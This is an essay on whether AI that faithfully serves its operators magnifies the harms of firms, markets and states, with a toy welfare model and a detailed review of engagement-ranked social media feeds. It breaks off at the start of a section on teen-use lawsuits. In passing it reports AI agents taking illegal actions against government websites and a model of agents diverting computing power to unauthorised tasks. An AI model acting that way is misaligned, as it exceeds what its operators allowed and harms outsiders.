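# Aligned AI and misaligned institutions: does AI that serves its operators magnify the faults of markets, firms and states?

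## The claim that faithful AI makes bad institutions worse

Alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of their work is concerned with only the operator's goals, meaning those of the firm, agency or person that runs the system and sets its task. Operators include a company with a customer-service chatbot, a ministry with a fraud-detection program and an army with targeting software.

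Several economists, sociologists and AI researchers have argued that alignment in this sense could succeed completely and still leave a large problem unsolved. Operators sometimes gain from actions that harm other people. An AI system that does exactly what such an operator wants will take those actions too, and may harm more people at lower cost than the staff it replaces.

The technology publisher O'Reilly (2023) gave an early popular version of this claim in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*. He borrowed from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross the idea that corporations are already "slow AIs" under one overriding command, to increase profits and shareholder value. O'Reilly argued that AI systems that corporations create, own and manage will inherit that command unless somebody changes the corporations.

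### Aligned with whom

Korinek and Balwit (2022) draw the distinction behind this argument most clearly in *Aligned with Whom?*. They call an AI system directly aligned (or, more plainly, operator-aligned) when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. A socially aligned system also takes into account the interests of the other people it affects.

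The gap between the two consists of externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated or charged for it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Korinek and Balwit's list includes surveillance that intrudes on privacy and software that tricks consumers into buying goods. It also includes positive externalities, such as a research tool whose benefits to society far exceed what its developer earns.

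They explain the distinction with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and wants it free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program still picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and Ted gets the biased hiring decisions he had tried to avoid. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the system did not do what Ted, its operator, wanted.

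Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, measured by clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. He finds out that the model sharply increases political polarisation and leaves it running. From his side nothing has gone wrong, because the model reached the goal he gave it and the harm fell on society at large.

Korinek and Balwit then change one detail. Suppose Mark is dismayed when he learns about the polarisation. The software is the same and so is the damage, yet now the case is a failure of direct alignment, since Mark gave the system too narrow a goal and got side effects he never wanted. Only his attitude separates the two stories, and outsiders can seldom see an attitude. They can see what an operator does once it knows. A firm that leaves a system running long after its own staff have reported the harm gives outsiders fairly good grounds for a conclusion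 about what it wanted. ("Wanted" is shorthand here. Korinek and Balwit describe organisations as having goals because the description helps to predict what they will do.)

Popular accounts often confuse Ted's kind of failure with Mark's. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) describes the danger of obedient AI that does "exactly what we ask, at scale and without mercy". In one of its examples, an AI system asked to end poverty eliminates the poor. No operator wanted that, and a better specification of the goal would prevent it. A better specification would make no difference to Mark in the original story, who asked for engagement and was content with what he got.

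Social alignment is harder to define because members of a society disagree. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking of outcomes, limited to choices on which there is general agreement, such as saving lives or not discriminating against minorities. A system is socially aligned if its choices do not contradict that ranking. The definition does not settle questions on which people truly disagree. A socially aligned system may still cause some losses to outsiders. When a company's better AI takes customers from a rival, for example, most societies accept the rival's loss as part of competition. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, accounts for disagreement by asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

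### The four premises

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers can make AI systems that serve their operators.
2. Many operators gain money, votes or power from things that harm other people.
3. AI lets those operators do more of these things.
4. The existing checks on them do not grow to match.

If all four premises hold, better operator-aligned AI leads to more harm wherever the operator's aims are bad for others. The third premise describes amplification, in which an institution pursues the same aim as before but at larger scale, at lower cost or with fewer internal obstacles. A check, in the fourth premise, is any institution or person able to stop or correct a firm or state, such as a court, regulator, auditor, journalist, voter or member of staff who refuses an order.

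Korinek and Balwit write that, until recently, societies governed AI by extension, imposing norms on operators, who passed those norms on to their systems. This works only if operators comply with the norms and systems do what operators want. Alignment research makes systems better at doing what operators want. If operators comply poorly with society's norms, that improvement carries their faults through to everyone the systems affect.

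The claim assumes that AI serves its operators faithfully, but AI systems in late 2026 do not do so with complete reliability. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, think that no technical fix is in sight. They built DBOT, a system of cooperating AI agents, to value companies the way their New York University colleague Aswath Damodaran does. Given the same facts, Damodaran produces the same valuation every time, while DBOT's valuations vary, with about two-thirds falling within roughly 7% of the average. Dhar and Sedoc also cite Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken illegal actions that exploited flaws in government websites.

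Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models the opposite of faithful service in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). The model's AI agents divert part of a firm's computing capacity to a task its owners never authorised. Prices limit this diversion, because it makes useful computing scarcer and so raises the return on using an extra unit in production. The risk of a loss shared by all humans weakens that limit. Diversion stays fairly low in Pinter's central estimate, but the estimate is little more than an informed guess, because its parameter values came from asking frontier AI models for plausible figures.

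These doubts narrow the first premise but don't refute it. The argument only requires AI to serve its operator well enough for the operator's purposes. An operator with a million cases to process can tolerate some variation in the results as long as the average suits it, especially if other people bear the consequences of the errors.

The least controversial part of the claim is that some operators profit from harm. O'Reilly's examples are fossil fuel companies that deny climate change, drug companies that peddle opioids and food companies that encourage obesity, and none of them needed AI. O'Reilly grants that directors and executives try to restrain their firms, but firms pay them in options on the stock whose price they are supposed to raise. Governments can fail in a related way. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings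 planned for doctors. This is a step towards capture, in which a public body serves the interests it is supposed to regulate, or its own rulers, instead of the public.

The word "many" is more debatable. Most trades benefit both sides, and even *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which warns that AI could end human influence over society, starts from the claim that economies and states are now "fairly aligned" with what people want. So the argument applies to particular markets and agencies, and anyone who makes it has to show in each case that the operator gains at other people's expense.

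Kulveit and colleagues briefly state the amplification premise as the fourth of six claims. Where social systems already reward outcomes that are bad for humans, they write, AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively. They predict this effect but do not measure it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, give a reason to expect it to come slowly. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a new capability affects the economy only after firms have built products, changed their workflows and dealt with regulation. Organisations with harmful aims have to go through these steps too.

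The fourth premise is the most interesting because nobody designed some of the checks at stake. Korinek and Balwit's example is surveillance. When watching people took a great deal of labour, governments kept it for high-value targets such as suspected major criminals. A law against mass surveillance would have been redundant, since no state could afford it. The cost of labour had protected people, but AI makes many forms of surveillance cheap.

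Kulveit and colleagues extend this to society as a whole. States and firms have needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out decisions, and this need has kept them attentive to what people want, apart from any pressure from voting or boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that harmful industries will easily hire competent AI workers, and that unions will lose leverage once employers can replace their members. Past regimes did terrible things while depending on human cooperation, so this dependence is a weak safeguard, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that without it even the limits it did place on bad government would disappear.

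Korinek and Balwit's own paper contains evidence on the other side. When individual loan officers decided who got credit, it was hard to tell whether the decisions were biased, and this is easier with an algorithm. Automation can therefore make an operator harder to check, but it can also make checking easier if someone has the access and the legal power to look.

### Why institutions drift from what people value

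The four premises assume that institutions have aims at odds with the public's. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, try to explain how this happens. They start from the same observation as Korinek and Balwit, that a system perfectly aligned with the organisation operating it can still do harm if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other institutions and individuals. The "stack" is their term for the layers from the individual user, through AI systems and companies, up to markets and governments.

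Their main explanation is that incentives at one layer distort information about what people value at another. A user of a social network wants meaningful connection. The recommender system tracks this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Each of these measures is a proxy, a quantity used in place of a goal because it can be counted. Each proxy is related to the one before it, but a lonely person who scrolls until three in the morning still ends up counted as a success.

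They add that collective goals are hard to express. Their example, which doesn't involve AI, comes from schools. Political pressure puts the focus on standardised test scores, so policy debates become about how to raise them, and nobody gets to vote for a goal that many parents might share, such as creative or well-rounded citizens. Correction also arrives too late, because elections and regulation work over years or decades while the technology changes much faster.

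The account fits much ordinary experience, though Edelman and colleagues illustrate it rather than test it. It covers two situations that call for different treatment. Some operators want to serve people's deeper values but lack a good way to measure them. Better information would help these operators, and the paper's remedy, richer representations of values that it calls thick models, mostly provides that. Other operators know that compulsive use is bad for their users and make money from it. A richer description of users' values gives these operators no new reason to act on them. Edelman and colleagues also see the need to change incentives, so they call for co-alignment, which means changing AI systems and the institutions that use them at the same time so that both serve what people value.

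In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Noema, Weyl, Evans and White call alignment "a two-sided problem". Research has worked on fitting machines to human values but neglected the other side, which they name reverse alignment. This means creating and redesigning institutions, norms, skills and rules so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits widely. According to RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, Glen Weyl compared spending on AI to building the railways and the internet at an online discussion of the essay, and called the social investment in adapting to AI "minimal".

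Weyl and colleagues expect three kinds of failure if the neglect goes on. First, work would change faster than people can retrain or bargain, so productivity would rise without wider prosperity. Second, text, images and code would become easy to produce, while people's capacity to check them would stay limited. Third, states and large organisations would gain capacity without new constraints, because the tools that make a bureaucracy more capable also make it easier to monitor people and centralise control.

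The last of these comes closest to the argument about faithful AI, and the essay describes a legal mechanism for it. Building a case against someone used to take effort, and an agency could run only so many investigations at once. These limits stopped many meritless or vengeful uses of state power before they could spread. AI makes it easier to investigate, draft regulations and enforce the law, which mainly helps the executive branch because it does most of this work. Courts gain less and also face a flood of plausible-looking filings.

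Much of the rest of the essay is about institutions being unready, a milder complaint than their having bad aims. India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, shows how the two problems can overlap. Together with related payment systems, it brought hundreds of millions of people into banking, but its authentication failures have denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest. Weyl and colleagues add that the danger of such a database depends on the health of democracy in the state that runs it.

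Their historical evidence on the fourth premise favours neither side. American industrialisation in the 19th century concentrated power in business trusts and political machines that the institutions of the time could not restrain. Antitrust enforcement, independent regulators, labour unions and a professional civil service followed, and many of them survive. So checks can grow to match a new source of power, but these took decades to do so, and only did because journalists, reformers and politicians pushed for them.

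The main reply is that harmful aims in firms and states are an old problem of governance. On this view, governments should regulate what organisations do with AI, as Dhar and Sedoc propose, much as they have regulated banks, and should not ask AI developers to solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is mainly about deliberate misuse, also prefer ordinary policymaking to extraordinary measures, though they concede that the United States is not very good at it.

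### An illustrative model

A small model makes the logic of amplification exact. It is an illustration with arbitrary numbers and describes no real operator.

An operator chooses how much of some activity to carry out. Call the amount x; it could stand for messages sent, applicants screened or people watched. Each unit brings the operator a benefit b. Running the activity costs (c/2)x², so that every further unit costs a little more than the one before. Each unit also harms other people by h, and the operator neither pays for this harm nor takes it into account. It picks x to maximise

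bx − (c/2)x².

One more unit brings in b and costs cx. The operator expands until the two are equal, which happens at x = b/c, and its own gain is then b²/(2c). Total welfare is that gain minus the harm to everyone else:

b²/(2c) − h(b/c) = (b/c)(b/2 − h).

The sign of the total depends only on the second bracket. The operator gains an average of b/2 per unit after costs, so the activity does net harm if h is greater than b/2. Better AI lowers c, which raises b/c and so makes the total larger in size without changing its sign. The table shows what happens when b is 10 and better AI cuts c from 2 to 1, for a very harmful activity (h = 8) and a mildly harmful one (h = 3). The last column gives the total if the operator chose x with the harm to others in mind.

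| Harm per unit (h) | Cost (c) | Activity (x) | Operator's gain | Harm to others | Total welfare | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 40 | −15 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 80 | −30 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 24.5 |

Better AI magnifies the effect the institution already has, doubling the loss in one case and the benefit in the other. The operator's own gain rises from 25 to 50 in both cases, so an observer can't tell which case it is from the operator's eagerness to buy the better system.

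In the favourable case, total welfare rises from 10 to 20, but the harm to outsiders doubles from 15 to 30 and nobody compensates them. The total weights everyone's gains and losses equally, and as Korinek and Balwit note, there are other ways to judge. Under a rule in the spirit of John Rawls, which counts only the welfare of the worst-off, the change would not be an improvement if the people harmed were also the poorest. The gap between the actual total and the best possible one also doubles in both cases, from 16 to 32 when h is 8 and from 2.25 to 4.5 when h is 3, so getting the institution right becomes more valuable even where AI does good on balance.

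In the model, a check makes the operator bear the harm. Korinek and Balwit call taxes "a classic fix for externalities", and a charge equal to h on every unit would bring the operator to the best possible total at either level of c. Such a charge scales automatically as AI increases activity, because it applies to every unit. But many real checks have a fixed capacity. An inspectorate that can examine four cases a year would see four-fifths of the activity when x is 5 and two-fifths when x is 10. The fourth premise is about checks with a fixed capacity, and it is much weaker for checks that scale.

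The model also holds b and h constant, and AI could change both. A more accurate screening program may treat fewer applicants per thousand unfairly, and if h fell from 8 to below 5, the total in the first two rows would become positive. But h could just as well rise, for instance if a more persuasive system did more damage per message, so the direction depends on the case.

### Four questions for every case

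The premises and the model together suggest what to find out about any real system.

1. Did the system do what its operator wanted? If it did not, the case resembles Ted's résumé screener, and better engineering might have prevented the harm.
2. What did automation add? Institutions did harm with paper files and telephones too, so the comparison is with what the same operator did, or would have done, without the system.
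3. Who bore the cost, and could they object? People who can leave, complain or sue impose some of h on the operator, and people who do not know that a system has judged them cannot.
4. What corrected it, and how long did that take? A court, a journalist or a change of government may have stopped the harm, or the operator may have stopped by itself, which bears on the question of what it had wanted all along.

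## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Korinek and Balwit's Mark, who left his polarising model running, is fictional, but large platforms have ranked posts by predicted engagement for many years. Researchers have read parts of the code, compared ranked feeds with unranked ones and altered the feeds of thousands of volunteers. They have good evidence that engagement ranking favours angry and partisan posts, but much weaker evidence that it changes what people think. Some of their results also raise doubts about whether the ranking was even good for the platforms.

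### How ranking works

When a user opens the For You page on X (formerly Twitter), software assembles it in four stages. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced these stages through a published codebase of about 615,000 lines. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers whose posts match the user's interests and past interactions. Machine-learning models then score each candidate. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The last stage arranges the remaining posts and inserts advertisements.

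The score rests on predictions about actions. For every candidate, the models estimate the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, counted ten kinds of engagement in Twitter's ranking as of April 2023, including watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

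score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of one action and w₁ is its weight. The probabilities come from records of users' past actions. The company gives higher weights to actions it wants more of. A weight can be negative if the action signals dislike, such as tapping "not interested".

Suppose a platform gives a like 1 point, a reply 20 points and "not interested" −50 points. In this invented example, two posts compete for the top of one user's feed. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, and Post B is a jibe from a politician the user can't stand.

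| Action | Weight | Probability for A | Points for A | Probability for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| "Not interested" | −50 | 0.001 | −0.05 | 0.004 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.35 | | 0.62 |

The jibe ranks above the photo. The user is ten times as likely to like the photo, and four times as likely to tell the platform that the jibe is unwelcome, but the chance of an angry reply to the jibe outweighs both in the score, which counts angry and friendly replies the same.

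If a reply were worth fewer than 11 points, the photo would come first. If replies stayed at 20 points, the penalty for "not interested" would have to rise from 50 to 140 to put the photo first. So the jibe can reach the top without anybody at the company wanting it there, because someone set a high weight on replies for another reason, such as encouraging conversation.

### X and Meta in 2026

Bekavac and Mayer cite Solomon Messing's reading of Twitter's 2023 code. He reported that one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster interacted with it. Platforms adjust such weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and Twitter had already revised its own by the time that essay appeared.

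In January 2026 X published the code of its rebuilt feed algorithm. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) explains that an AI model has replaced hand-written rules and scores posts based on each user's past interactions. The model has the same architecture as Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to X, the final score is still a weighted combination of the predicted engagements.

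The newest figures come from Mick, a user who reads every release of the code with the help of an AI model, so they deserve some caution. According to Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from early December 2026, a like is worth 0.708 points and a reply between people who follow each other is worth 20. Such a reply is therefore worth about 28 likes, close to the 2023 ratio for replies in general. "Not interested" subtracts 55.72 points, up from 43.2 in August. X has also begun to label posts written to attract replies. Under its code these posts would lose their reply points, though Mick could not confirm that X had switched the rule on.

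X's published code is less informative than its length suggests. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. The missing parts include Grok's prompts and internal parameters. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considers the newer code less transparent than it seems. Earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, but such a preference would be much harder to find inside a trained model.

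Outsiders know even less about Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was working on merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. A language model could in principle tell an angry reply from a friendly one. Meta could use that ability to make the feed less hostile or to find the posts most likely to provoke, depending on what the company rewards.

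### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that led to conversations between friends and family. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but said that time would be more valuable to them.

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents, copied by former employee Frances Haugen, which showed that Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. The new formula gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment or message. Facebook wanted to measure what users valued more closely than time on the site did, but the new formula was still a proxy.

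Publishers and politicians soon noticed the effects of the change. The Journal reported that one Polish party told Facebook the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent or toxic posts were unusually common among reshared material. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* recounts that posts that drew the angry-face reaction emoji kept users engaged, and that company data scientists found these posts disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and fake news.

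Facebook's next decisions are evidence of what it wanted, which is the difference between the two versions of Mark's story. Staff proposed removing the boost for posts that the model predicted people would reshare down long chains. Zuckerberg accepted this in 2020 for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, he would not go further if it would substantially reduce meaningful social interactions. Facebook was quicker to stop giving weight to the angry emoji. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that the company had cut the emoji's weight in steps to zero by September 2020, after which users saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

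Facebook answered, correctly, that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before it existed. The documents also come from a company with many teams that disagreed, so they are poor evidence of a single corporate intention. But they do show that senior managers knew of the side effects, weighed them against the engagement target, and kept the target for most topics.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) interpret the 2018 change as giving more weight to active engagement and increasing personalisation. In their small model of this combination, readers arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of news items and click on one. Each click adds one point to the item's popularity. If the reader also "highlights" the item, which represents liking or sharing it, the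 item gains up to 100 more points. A second setting controls how much left-wing readers' clicks affect the list that right-wing readers see, and vice versa.

The simulations used reader behaviour estimated from an experiment with human participants, in which people with extreme views highlighted more than moderates did. This difference was enough to move items popular with the most extreme readers up the list. Moderate readers then saw those items first and clicked on them more, which pushed them up further. A second experiment with human participants compared a neutral ranking with one that strongly rewarded highlights and strongly personalised the list, and found the same drift towards items popular with extreme readers. It tested both settings together, so only the simulations separate their effects. The second experiment measured what people read, not what they came to believe.

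### What engagement ranking selects

Audits of real feeds support the same conclusion. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order. The chronological tweets serve as a baseline because they reflect the user's own choice of whom to follow.

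Tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary, here within the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Partisanship and hostility towards the opposing political side were each 0.24 standard deviations higher. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. Readers also reported feeling angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, though slightly happier too.

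Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So for political tweets, the measure the company optimised did not match what users said they wanted.

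Ziv Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in autumn 2024. They compared the For You and Following feeds of 715 American users with each user's answers to a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. X was more likely to boost posts into the For You feed if they clashed with the user's values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The clash arose mainly through replies, because people mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with but replied to things that annoyed them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, as reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but seemed to affect the ranking far more than that share would suggest.

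The politician's jibe in the worked example is an instance of this. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein could not say whether this was because X had more right-wing posts or because Democrats were more willing to argue with them.

When people can say what they want from a feed, they ask for something other than what engagement ranking gives them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feeds should promote, and a language model labelled posts for those values. The resulting ranking had no correlation with the engagement-based one. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished between what draws engagement and what an ideal feed should put first.

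All this evidence comes from volunteers, who don't perfectly represent the platforms' users. Milli and colleagues' participants, for instance, were younger than Twitter users in general and more of them were Democrats. But the researchers checked the participants' judgments against labels from the language model GPT-4 and got similar results. The finding is a solid description of what engagement ranking selected on Twitter and X in those years.

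### Whether it changes attitudes

Experiments on attitudes have mostly measured affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. A common method is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Academics and Meta together ran the largest early experiments, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. One moved users to a chronological feed. Others removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) sums up the results as robust null effects on polarisation and other political attitudes. The chronological feed did reduce how much people used the platforms, so the change was large enough for them to notice. Critics have objected that Meta's emergency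 measures around the election altered the ordinary ranking used as the comparison.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues later tested feed ranking on X without the platform's cooperation. Their browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up the feed for some users and down for others. After ten days, users who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more of it felt colder.

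Gauthier and colleagues compared X's chronological feed with its ranked For You feed over seven weeks, with nearly 5,000 users. Affective polarisation did not change, but turning on the For You feed shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the shift persisted after users went back to the chronological feed. The researchers traced this to a lasting change in the accounts people followed. The For You feed had led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed.

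Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third added posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, a fourth added posts that both sides would probably find valuable, and the fifth added stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics.

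Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move an average person by about one percentile. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the change reversed roughly two and a half years of that rise. Two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect when examined separately: the one that also demoted outrage and the one that added news.

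The researchers detected no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, news knowledge or well-being. Nearly half of the 17,095 people who installed the extension dropped out of the final sample, though the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed.

### Why audits find more than experiments

The audits report differences of a quarter to three-quarters of a standard deviation, while the experiments report a few hundredths. This is partly because they measure different things. Audits measure posts, and one post can be much angrier than another. Experiments measure feelings about political parties, which people form over a lifetime from family, work, television and events, so even a large change in one source should move them only a little. In Milli and colleagues' study, the tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier, but readers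 felt only 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents, even though they answered immediately after reading each tweet.

People who join a study have usually spent years with the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests that removing the algorithm does not undo the changes it has already made to which accounts they follow. If a study finds that switching to a chronological feed has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the ranking never had one.

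Experiments with individual users are also limited in what they can detect, because they change a few thousand feeds while everybody else goes on posting as before. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, politicians, journalists and influencers would adapt, as the Polish party did in 2018. Marketers study the ranking weights so that they can adapt too. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains to them how to work within X's published code.

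Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a simulation to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then gave every simulated user a chronological feed. In every month, the audiences of different outlets overlapped more, a collective change that surveys of individual attitudes would miss. The result depends on the model, which tended to make audiences look more separate than they really were. The model also took the leaders' posts as given, so it can't show how politicians would have changed their behaviour.

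Despite this evidence, feeds may have little influence on most people's politics. Stray and colleagues note that most users rarely encounter misleading or untrustworthy content, so a better ranking would have little to remove. But they also expect their estimate to be too low, because the extension could not reach phones, where most use happens. The effect of engagement ranking on a whole society over ten years remains unknown.

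### The algorithm and the audience

Platforms can reply that they only give people what they want. In the best known dispute of this kind, many writers claimed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step down a "rabbit hole" into extreme videos. Later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they had gone looking for them. One of these studies, by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), described the users who arrived this way as resentful.

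The Twitter audit partly answers this reply, because it started from the accounts each user had chosen to follow and still found more anger in Twitter's selection. But a person may follow a measured commentator and prefer the commentator's angriest posts, so Milli and colleagues asked participants about each tweet. They then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection.

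The third feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side, and it became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from opponents. People disliked being insulted but did not much mind insults aimed at the other side. Epstein has a related worry that feeds built from users' stated values might become echo chambers. What users say they want is therefore another imperfect target, and companies that train chatbots on users' approval have the same problem. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, the third feed contained more of the other side's views and much less abuse.

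The influence of the algorithm is also harder to separate from that of the audience than the YouTube dispute suggests. Ranked feeds introduce users to new accounts, and when users follow those accounts, the follows later count as free choices. A fair division of the blame would assign a large share to the audience, since people do reply to jibes, but would hold the company responsible for weighting a reply as heavily as twenty likes.

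### Whether the ranking served the platforms

The argument about faithful AI assumes that the operator gains from the harm. Stray and colleagues' figures on time spent test this assumption. Their alternative rankings cut active use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit. On X they raised it by about 19 seconds, and the estimates for four of the five alternatives were positive. The researchers conclude that not every platform is on the Pareto frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business, where a company could not do better on one without doing worse on the other.

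Facebook appears to have been close to it. Kinder ranking there meant a nontrivial loss of attention. If a billion people each spent 22 seconds less a day, the company would lose about 6 million hours of attention daily. This looks like the original Mark, whose system harms other people by doing what he asked.

X looks more like the Mark who gave his system too narrow a goal. Its formula rewarded replies, and replies to infuriating posts may have brought in less time than a calmer feed would have. Other explanations are possible, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and X's owner may care about more than minutes of use. Still, in August 2026 X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke anger, and that the company had been aware of it. X had just boosted the predictor 15-fold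 for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. No outside measurement confirms that figure. If it is right, a single improvement to the weights removed much of the problem, nearly two years after Epstein and colleagues collected their data.

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people given the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. A feed can therefore benefit the country slightly while serving its users slightly worse. A company that perfectly satisfied its users would still have no reason to provide that public benefit, which makes polarisation an externality. Harm to the users themselves is a separate issue, and it is central to the lawsuits over teenagers' use of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

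Pisani and colleagues looked for a ranking that would suit everybody and found one that raised engagement, spread users' attention over more sources and reduced the separation of audiences. The chronological feed improved diversity and reduced separation about ten times as much, but it lowered engagement. Within their model, then, a company acting in its own interest could make some of these improvements but would have to give up engagement to achieve the rest.

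The main outside check so far is the European Union's Digital Services Act. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that their recommender systems create, give approved researchers access to data, and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. The last requirement protects only users who choose the alternative feed.

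## The lawsuits over teenage use of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Compulsive use is easier to bring to court than polarisation because it harms the users themselves, whereas nobody can sue a platform for making a country slightly more hostile. A family can sue over a daughter who could not stop scrolling, and a state can sue on behalf of thousands of such families. American plaintiffs have brought such cases against Meta and the companies behind YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. They won large sums from Meta, along with firm limits on how long teenagers may use its apps, but the ranking that determines what teenagers see there is almost unchanged.

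### From the leak to the settlement

The Wall Street Journal's reports of September 2021, based on the documents Haugen had copied, also showed that the company knew Instagram could damage young people's mental health and body image, especially girls'. That May, 44 state attorneys general had already asked Facebook to drop a planned Instagram for children under 13, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). A bipartisan group of attorneys general began an investigation in November, and dozens of states sued in October 2023.

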